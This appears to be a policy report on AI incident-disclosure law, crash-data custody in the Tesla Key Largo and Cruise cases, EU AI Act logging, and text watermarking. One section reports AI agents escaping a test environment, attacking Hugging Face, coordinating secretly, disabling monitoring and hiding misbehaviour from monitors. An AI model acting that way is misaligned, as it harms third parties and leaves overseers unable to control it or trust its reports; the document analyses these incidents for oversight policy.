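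Three of these four categories apply only after harm has occurred. A rule like this would not have covered the hot-air duct that burst on a Nimrod in 2004, because nobody was killed. Yet the burst was one of the best warnings the Royal Air Force had before it lost Nimrod XV230. Investigators learn a great deal from near misses because they are more common than disasters and leave witnesses and equipment intact.

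### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, together with changes that brought it closer to SB 53 (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. The RAISE Act also exempts universities engaged in research and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that this territorial limit might help the law survive a constitutional challenge, since US states may not unduly burden interstate trade. The shorter deadline gets information to the state sooner, but developers still don't have to report incidents that fall outside the law's definition.

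Illinois made a more important change by requiring independent safety audits of frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, as the first in the United States to do so. Each year an outside auditor will have to determine whether the developer follows its own framework. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These audits could catch a developer that skips its promised tests, but they would do less about a framework that promises very little, since the developer could easily comply with it.

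### The case for "trust but verify"

SB 53 grew out of an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains this approach as a response to a dilemma. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for better evidence may expose the public to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to produce that evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then verify what the companies say.

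This is a sensible approach, provided the verification happens, but critics doubted early on that it would. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law firm Akerman likewise found no clear mechanism in California or New York for checking that developers follow their frameworks.

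Singer and colleagues defend SB 53 as a critical first step but argue that California still has to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI systems, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials also have to decide how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports to prioritise. Since contributing to the report, one writer has moved to Anthropic, another to Cal OES, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. These moves may matter to readers, although a company hoping for light regulation would gain little from a report that calls for more scrutiny.

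### What the first year produced

Large developers were publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, the major developers had already made this an industry practice, but some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. The law therefore mainly made the promises in these frameworks enforceable.

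Much less is known about incident reports. Developers and members of the public submit them to Cal OES through a confidential portal. According to the software company ObjectSecurity, the state must publish anonymised annual summaries starting in 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports Cal OES has received, if any. New York's missing hiring audits created similar uncertainty, but in California the state at least knows how many reports it has.

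Companies have disclosed dozens of incidents in which they lost control of a model, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, says it is unclear whether the law required companies to report any of them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the agents in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. They got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The facts became public in stages, through several routes:

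| Date in 2026 | What became public | Who disclosed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July | OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| Within days | Anthropic's and Meta's models had escaped from tests too | Anthropic and Meta |
| August | About 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack | METR |
| By mid-September | OpenAI-linked agents had allegedly caused further incidents | Outside researchers |
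| Early October | Agents working inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring | OpenAI |
| By November | Five agents had run commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July | OpenAI |
| 16 November | OpenAI had allegedly told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | California's Attorney General |

None of these facts is known to have come from a report under SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that the break-in fell outside California's disclosure rules and that OpenAI revealed it anyway. The company deserves credit for disclosing it, though the incident would have been hard to keep quiet because the victim was another company. When an escape affects only the developer's own computers, there is no outside victim to report it.

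Federal law did not fill the gap either. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that listed companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and that every state has a law on leaks of personal data. But if a company discovers alarming behaviour in testing and none of these rules apply, it may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

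Unlike OpenAI's announcement, METR's findings come from an independent investigation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The board worked much like a built-in transparency mechanism, although nobody had designed it as a safety record. METR also concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This is less certain than the finding that they communicated, since models can be wrong about their own reasons.

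METR still depended on OpenAI for access to the evidence. But OpenAI did not disclose in its 21 July announcement that hundreds of agents were involved.

Whether SB 53 should have applied depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but no deaths or bodily injuries have been reported, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion. The best argument for a mandatory report is that the definition includes a category for models that deceive their developer, and the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's models conceal their misbehaviour from monitors. OpenAI could reply that the break-in happened during an evaluation, but the law's exception is for tests designed to provoke deception, and this evaluation was meant to test the agents' cybersecurity skills. A court might also ask whether the behaviour showed a materially higher risk of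 catastrophe.

### What the lawsuit added

California began a formal investigation after the break-in. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Fifteen states had also demanded answers from the company, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes.

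Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the allegation that OpenAI officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, gives the same figure. This is the most important new claim in the lawsuit because it suggests that the Hugging Face break-in was an unusually serious example of a common problem. But it is hard to judge severity from the number alone, since an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and a swarm of agents that attacked another company could both count as a loss of control.

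Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If this is accurate, verification failed even when the state used subpoenas. A mandatory report on each incident would have given investigators a list to start from.

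The complaint also alleges that before the attack, OpenAI ignored its own policies, deliberately left out safeguards during testing that it includes in public products, and overlooked obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. A developer can have good reasons to remove safeguards in a test, since it can't measure a model's full hacking ability if the model refuses to hack. But removing them makes the test environment more important, because it may be the only barrier between the model and the internet.

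OpenAI denies that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also says it has created a framework for identifying and disclosing misaligned behaviour and has engaged constructively with the Attorney General.

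OpenAI is right that other companies have had similar incidents. Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI has also published more about the July attack than the law required. However, neither point addresses the allegation that OpenAI withheld information about other incidents from the state. The court has not yet ruled on that allegation.

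According to Smalley, the suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, the same as for California's training-data summaries. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, whereas 80 violations of SB 53 could cost up to $80 million. A court might count the violations differently. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, which may matter more to the company than a fine.

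### Incidents that nobody detects

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, counted from the day they discover it. If a developer's monitoring misses a model's escape, or its staff see the signs but do not recognise them, the 15 days do not begin. A state agency that receives no reports in a year cannot easily tell whether there were no incidents or developers missed them.

Whether the state learns of an incident depends on whether the law covers it and whether the developer detects and reports it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer loses control of its agents 100 times in a year. The law covers 10 of these incidents, and the developer detects 60% of those 10 and reports 95% of the ones it detects.

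| Change | Expected reports |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.7 |
| The developer reports everything it detects that the law covers | 6 |
| The law covers all 100 incidents | 57 |
| The law covers all 100 and the developer detects 90% | 85.5 |

Higher penalties for failing to report would mainly affect the cases in the second row, where there is little to gain. They could also do harm, because a developer that must report whatever it finds has a reason to look less carefully. A reporting duty therefore needs a separate duty to monitor.

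In August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to call for changes to SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, the stages at which the July agents escaped. However, it would define a serious incident narrowly, as behaviour that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face incident but apparently not the agents that ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, even though an attack on the developer may show a loss of control just as clearly. OpenAI asked separately for stronger protection of developers' internal controls.

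Monitoring also has to work when a model is trying to avoid it. The complaint cites OpenAI's finding, from early October, that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Monitoring that agents can disable is least reliable during the incidents a regulator most needs to hear about. Outside researchers found some of the later incidents allegedly involving OpenAI's agents, so people outside the company can sometimes detect what its monitoring misses, but only if an agent leaves traces outside the company's network.

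In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to widen California's law. It would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and would require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents. The disclosure requirement matters more for cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which hurt nobody and so would not have met even the lower threshold.

Governor Gavin Newsom's administration has proposed going further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations from November for wider incident reporting, state safety standards and independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown. Newsom vetoed a bill with some of these measures in 2024. The recommendations would need new legislation,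 but Newsom has already signed two laws that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 establishes a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

Federal policy has relied on voluntary commitments. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes companies starting to adopt a self-regulatory framework that President Trump laid out, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump and the companies signed it on 29 September 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force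 sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

These commitments could help with detection, which SB 53 largely leaves to the developer. An internal safety team can look for incidents that product and research staff have no time or incentive to investigate. An outside auditor can then check how much the team misses, for example by staging harmless simulated escapes without warning and counting how many the team catches.

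The accord could also bring in auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But the companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first contracts may not give auditors the access they need. The companies also choose and pay the auditors, as employers do under New York City's hiring law. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment does not face the penalties of a disclosure law, but the Federal Trade Commission might still act against it if it made misleading claims about safety.

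An auditor's findings may not reach the public or the state either. If an auditor told a developer about an escape the developer had missed, the developer would then have discovered the incident, and SB 53's 15-day reporting period could start. But under the law's current definition, the developer would usually not have to report the escape unless it had hurt someone.

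## Crash recorders and the Tesla collision at Key Largo

California's frontier AI law works only if a developer notices an incident, decides that the law covers it and reports it. A crash recorder saves its data automatically, but somebody still has to recover and read it. In aviation, independent investigators do this, but after a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2019 the job fell to the carmaker, which said for years that it could not find the data.

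### Flight recorders

An airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores figures such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls, and a cockpit voice recorder. Both run throughout the flight and overwrite their oldest data, so after an accident they hold the last 25 hours of flight data and, on many aircraft, the last two hours of sound. The memory sits in an armoured and insulated case, usually near the tail. Current standards require it to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C. A beacon sends out pulses underwater so that searchers can find the case.

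The rules on custody matter as much as the recorders' armour. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, gives accident investigators control of the wreckage and access to the recorders. In the United States, the airline must preserve the recorders until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, takes custody of them. The NTSB reads them in its own laboratory. The airline and the manufacturer can help to interpret the data, but nobody has to rely on either company to search its own files.

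Even this system loses evidence. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The aircraft landed safely, but nobody cut power to the voice recorder in time, so it recorded over the audio of the emergency. That December, both recorders on a Jeju Air 737 stopped about four minutes before the plane crashed in South Korea.

### Recorders in cars and robots

The event data recorder in an ordinary car saves data only when a crash triggers it. Under US rules, the trigger is an airbag inflating or the car's speed changing by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The recorder has traditionally kept five seconds of speed, braking and accelerator data from before the impact. A rule adopted in December 2024 lengthens this to 20 seconds for later models. Hitting a pedestrian may not trigger the recorder, because a person's body barely slows a car.

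The manufacturer must make sure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available, and under a 2015 federal law the data belong to the car's owner or lessee. An investigator with the owner's consent or a court order can therefore read the data without the manufacturer's help.

An ordinary event data recorder was not designed to show whether a person or a computer was driving. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that can keep themselves in lane on motorways, requires a separate recorder for this. It records when the system switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre. German law requires similar data on handovers between driver and system, and extends the storage period from six months to three years if there has been an accident.

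Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a fuller recorder for robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). It would log the robot's sensor data and internal decisions so that investigators could work out why the robot acted as it did. IEEE 7001 includes the same idea in its higher transparency levels for accident investigators. Such a log is easiest to produce when the robot follows explicit rules, because the designers can have it record which rule applied.

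| Recorder | When it saves data | What it holds | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft recorders | Throughout the flight | Flight data and cockpit sound | Accident investigators |
| Car event data recorder | In a crash | Seconds of speed, braking and similar data | Anyone with the tool and legal permission |
| Automated-driving recorder | When the system's status changes | Times of handovers and emergency manoeuvres | Anyone with legal permission, through a standard interface |
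| Ethical black box (proposed) | Continuously | Sensor data and internal decisions | Accident investigators |
| Tesla's collision snapshot, 2019 | After a collision | Video, vehicle data and Autopilot data | In practice, Tesla |

### The missing snapshot

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot controls speed and steering, but the driver remains responsible. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), the car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, was standing beside the Tahoe with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

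Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* reports from the trial transcripts that the car packed its video and other data into a single file and uploaded it within about three minutes of the collision. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking a file marks it for deletion, but the contents stay on the chip until something overwrites them.

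The police officer investigating the crash, Corporal David Riso, asked Tesla for help that spring. He later testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he did not need a subpoena and dictated the wording of his request. Electrek reports that he received an owner's manual and data from the car's entertainment system, including call logs, but not the snapshot. In June Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data were corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla withdrew that account after finding evidence against it.

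Benavides Leon's family sued in 2021, Angulo sued in 2022, and the court combined the cases. From May 2023 their lawyers asked Tesla for the crash data and for an "augmented video", which shows what the car detected and planned. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out Tesla's explanation for not producing them. Tesla found video from the forward-facing cameras and some diagnostic logs. It normally locates a snapshot by the ID number of the car's Autopilot computer or of the trip, but said that neither number turned up the snapshot from this crash. It concluded that the car had never sent it, and after two court hearings in 2024 still maintained that it had nothing more to produce.

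That August the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. They hired a hacker known online as greentheonly, who had long been recovering data from wrecked Teslas. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but the hacker objected because this could trigger automatic updates that would overwrite the file. The parties agreed to work from a copy of the chip instead. In October, at a Starbucks near Miami airport, he found the deleted snapshot within minutes, along with the server's confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

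### What the snapshot showed

In the video made from the snapshot, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. It still plans a path straight through the parked Tahoe. The plaintiffs also argued that other logs showed the radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away.

At a steady 62 mph, a car covers 91 feet a second, so it is 1.9 seconds from impact at 170 feet and 1.3 seconds at 116 feet. Hard braking on a dry road would stop a car from that speed in roughly 160 feet. A computer that braked fully at 170 feet might just have avoided the collision, and one that braked fully at 116 feet could have cut the speed at impact to about 33 mph. A driver who first looked up at 170 feet would have used most of that distance reacting, but one who had been watching the road could have seen the stop sign and the flashing light sooner.

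Both sides therefore used the same data to support their case. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that the snapshot was "amazingly helpful" because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. Tesla (2025) added in a post-trial motion that McGee had received an audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds, including one that cruise control would not brake because his foot was on the accelerator.

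The plaintiffs' expert found no "Take Over Immediately" alert, although the system could issue one. He also found that Autopilot stayed on even though the car's map marked the area as restricted for Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function. These findings are compatible with Tesla's list of warnings. The snapshot could show what the car detected and displayed, but the jury still had to decide whether a safely designed car would have done more.

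### Negligence, the verdict and the appeal

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it, and asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule in their favour without a trial. She refused in April 2025, finding too little evidence that Tesla had intended to withhold the data, and described its conduct as a "negligent failure to timely locate and produce evidence". She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the data. The plaintiffs had to meet a very high standard of proof, so her ruling does not show that the failure was innocent. A software engineer who managed part of the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database.

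On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% to blame, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. The missing data may have influenced the punitive award. Tesla complained that Judge Bloom ruled its handling of the data irrelevant to punitive damages only after the jury had heard the evidence, and that she still let the plaintiffs cite it as a sign that Tesla knew its car was defective. The jurors did not have to give reasons, but one of the plaintiffs' experts told the press that she thought they had awarded the punitive damages because of a cover-up. If so, they punished Tesla for something the judge had not found to be deliberate.

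Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 9 July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. They want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the losses, which would reduce the total to about $172 million. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group, argues that Tesla should pay no punitive damages because it followed industry standards and the driver was mostly at fault. If the court does allow them, the group wants them capped at Tesla's share of the losses, for a total of about $86 million. *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a page by the U.S. Chamber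 of Commerce, which also supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

### Recording worked, custody failed

The recording system at Key Largo worked almost perfectly. The car saved the evidence automatically and sent a copy off the vehicle within minutes. The problem afterwards was access, because only Tesla could readily find and read the file. The police held the car's computer for five years but relied on Tesla, the company under investigation, to tell them what was on it.

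Outsiders could not tell from Tesla's answer, that it had no snapshot, whether the car had never sent one, the company had lost track of it or someone was hiding it. Intent matters a great deal in deciding how to punish Tesla, but in all three cases the family would have been left without the data if the hacker had not recovered the file. He succeeded because the police had kept the computer and nothing had overwritten the data. He says he could not do this after a crash today, because Tesla has tightened its controls. Better security protects drivers from thieves and makes evidence harder to tamper with, but it also makes outsiders more dependent on the manufacturer. Regulators could reduce that dependence by extending the rule for event data recorders to snapshots, so that investigators can always get a tool that reads them.

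### The Cruise crash

Tesla said it could not find its data, whereas Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had its video within hours of a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

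The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its response, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise's staff tried to play the video in those meetings, but a poor internet connection interfered, and they did not mention the dragging. The company's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also left out the dragging.

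The omission became known because regulators could compare the company's account with a recording. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and it paid another $500,000 in an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

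### The Standing General Order

Cruise had to file those reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, a disclosure duty introduced in June 2021. It requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or a driver-assistance system such as Autopilot, was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order would now cover a crash like the one at Key Largo. But the report is a form with a written description of the crash, and the company does not have to attach its recordings, though NHTSA can demand them later.

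NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, instead of one. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only sign of severity is that a vehicle needed towing. For automated vehicles, they must report minor crashes only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. NHTSA wanted to reduce paperwork that added little to safety, and a longer deadline can produce more accurate reports. But extra time would not have helped in Cruise's case, because the company also left the dragging out of the update it filed ten days after the crash.

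NHTSA publishes the reports but warns against using them to rank manufacturers. They don't include how far each company's vehicles have driven, so a large fleet looks worse than a small one with the same crash rate. Companies also differ in how they learn of crashes. If two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes, but one learns of 95 from data its cars send automatically and the other learns of 20 from customers' complaints, the first will seem almost five times as dangerous. Several companies may report the same crash. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the description of a crash as confidential business information. The reports are more useful for spotting types of crashes that deserve investigation, such as cars on Autopilot hitting parked emergency vehicles.

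### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks, significant changes to the system and problems in its operation. It specifies the logs' contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as police use of face recognition on a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. They need not include inputs that produced no match, so a system that overlooks a wanted person need not keep that person's image.

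Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. Authorities can request access to the logs. These duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest. They will not apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through separate vehicle approval rules.

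The Key Largo case suggests that six months is short. Benavides Leon's family sued almost two years after the crash and requested the data four years after it. Under a six-month minimum alone, Tesla could have deleted the snapshot in October 2019. Article 12 also leaves the logs with the companies that have most to lose from them, and it does not expressly require a format that would reveal later alterations. Another EU law, the new Product Liability Directive, gives companies a reason to preserve evidence. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, but such a rule would have made it much riskier for Tesla to say that it could not find the data.

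### What a log leaves unexplained

Even a complete log may not show why a system made a decision. After the San Francisco crash, engineers found that the Cruise taxi had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over instead of staying where it was. They could discover this because the software had a separate step for classifying collisions and recorded the result. If a single neural network turns camera images into steering and braking, there may be no such step to record. The log would contain the images and the movements of the wheel, but the millions of calculations between them would have no obvious meaning.

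Investigators can learn more by experimenting. If they have the images from the crash and the version of the network that was running at the time, they can run it again with one thing changed, for instance with the parked car removed or the road better lit. If the planned path changes, they have found a cause in the interventionist sense described earlier. They still won't know what inside the network made the difference, or which other scenes would lead to the same mistake. Even if the log is complete, the old network may no longer be available, because carmakers replace their software every few weeks and Article 12 does not expressly require providers of high-risk systems to keep old versions.

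## Watermarks in AI-generated text under the EU AI Act

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words that readers cannot see but that software with the right secret key can detect. The watermark is part of the text, whereas the logs that Article 12 of the AI Act requires will stay with the companies that provide or use the AI system. Since 2 August 2026, the disclosure duties in Article 50 have required providers to build in a mechanism that puts machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video their systems generate.

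Companies had little reason to watermark text if their rivals did not. By August 2024, OpenAI's text watermark and detector had been ready for about a year, but the company was divided over releasing them, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In a survey for the company, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users reportedly said they would use it less if it watermarked its text and a rival did not. A law that also binds rivals removes much of the worry about losing users to them.

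### What providers must mark and deployers must label

Article 50 gives providers and deployers different duties:

| | Providers | Deployers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the duty covers | Text, images, audio and video that their systems generate or substantially alter | Deepfakes, and AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest |
| What they must do | Add a machine-readable mark and make a detector available | Add a label that people notice without special tools |
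| Main exceptions | Standard editing and other minor changes | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility |

Systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Providers that do not comply risk the same maximum fine as under the training-data rules, according to figures in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

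In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) distinguishes editing from generation. A provider need not mark corrections to grammar, translations or source code. It must mark summaries, and rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning.

For deployers, the exception for reviewed text matters most. A newspaper that publishes an AI summary of its own article about a town council decision must label the summary unless an editor has properly reviewed it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, not just correct the spelling. Under the Code of Practice that accompanies Article 50, publishers are expected to document their review procedures rather than each review. A reader who sees no label therefore can't tell whether an editor checked the text or the publisher ignored the rule. The provider's hidden mark could help, because an authority that finds one in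 an unlabelled article has a reason to ask who reviewed the text.

The Commission published the Code on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Signatories can use its measures to show the authorities that they comply with Article 50, while other companies have to do so by other means. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The Commission's list has since grown to 95 signatories for the providers' section and 192 for the deployers' section, with some organisations in both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the providers' section. The list doesn't include SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) or Midjourney, which shared last place in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

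The Act requires marks and detectors to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. No existing technique meets all four criteria, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) therefore generally asks for two layers in files: signed metadata attached to the file and a watermark in the content itself. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, needs no mark.

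### How a text watermark works

A language model writes by repeatedly estimating how likely each possible next token is and then picking one, partly at random. After "The weather today was cold and", for example, "grey" and "overcast" would both do. A watermark uses such choices to leave a pattern. The simplest version, which UNU describes, uses a "green list":

1. The software combines a secret key with the last few words to produce a number that looks random.
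2. It uses this number to sort the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. The same word may be green in one sentence and red in the next.
3. The model leans towards green words wherever several words would do.
4. A detector with the same key later repeats the sorting for every word in a text and counts the green ones.

Someone who writes without the key will use green words about half the time. The detector therefore measures how far the count is from half, in standard deviations. If a text has n words, this score is

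z = (number of green words − n/2) / (√n / 2)

Suppose the watermark raises the share of green words to 62%. A text of 200 words then has 124 green words instead of the expected 100. The standard deviation is about 7.1, so z is 24 / 7.1, or 3.4. The same 62% is much weaker evidence in a short text and much stronger evidence in a long one:

| Words | Green words | z | How often chance would produce at least this many |
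| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 31 | 1.7 | About once in 22 texts |
| 200 | 124 | 3.4 | About once in 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 620 | 7.6 | Less than once in a trillion |

These figures use the bell-curve approximation and treat each word as independent evidence. A detector has to discount repeated phrases because the same phrase produces the same colours every time.

If a university screened 10,000 essays that students had written themselves, a detector set to z = 1.7 would wrongly flag about 450 of them. At z = 3.4 it would flag about three. With 50-word texts, a detector strict enough to avoid false accusations would miss most watermarked texts, which is why the Code has a length threshold. If each word in the example stands for one token, the 200-word text is exactly long enough to need a watermark. The Code describes detection at this length as having only a "basic level of reliability" and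 asks for low error rates without setting a figure.

### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

Favouring words on a green list distorts how often the model uses each word. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, described in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, can avoid this by running a tournament between possible next words.

The software first draws entries according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely word may enter several times and an absurd one almost never does. It then uses the key and the preceding words to give each word a score of 0 or 1 for every round. In an invented example with two rounds, the four entries are "overcast", "grey", "overcast" again and "windy", with these scores:

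| Word | Round 1 | Round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| overcast | 0 | 1 |
| grey | 1 | 0 |
| windy | 1 | 1 |

In the first round, "grey" beats one copy of "overcast" and "windy" beats the other. In the final, "windy" beats "grey", so the model writes "windy". When two words have the same score, the software picks the winner at random. After a different sentence, the scores would differ and "overcast" might win. Over all possible scores, each word wins exactly as often as the model would have chosen it without a watermark.

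DeepMind's main experiments used 30 rounds. That would take more than a billion entries for each word, so the software calculates the outcome instead of drawing them all.

The detector looks up the scores of the words that actually appear in a text and averages them. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* gives the formula for a text of n tokens and m rounds:

z = (average score − ½) / √(1 / (4mn))

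With 200 tokens and 30 rounds, the detector averages 6,000 scores. In human text the average would be very close to 0.50, so even 0.52 gives a z-score of 3.1, which about one in 1,000 human texts would reach by chance. Each round favours high scores only slightly, but the detector can combine thousands of these small effects.

DeepMind tested whether its watermark affected quality by applying it to some of the Gemini chatbot's responses. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates for marked and unmarked text differed by about 0.01 percentage points and the thumbs-down rates by about 0.02. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate experiment, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. The watermark was harder to detect when the model had few plausible words to choose from.

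### Claude's version

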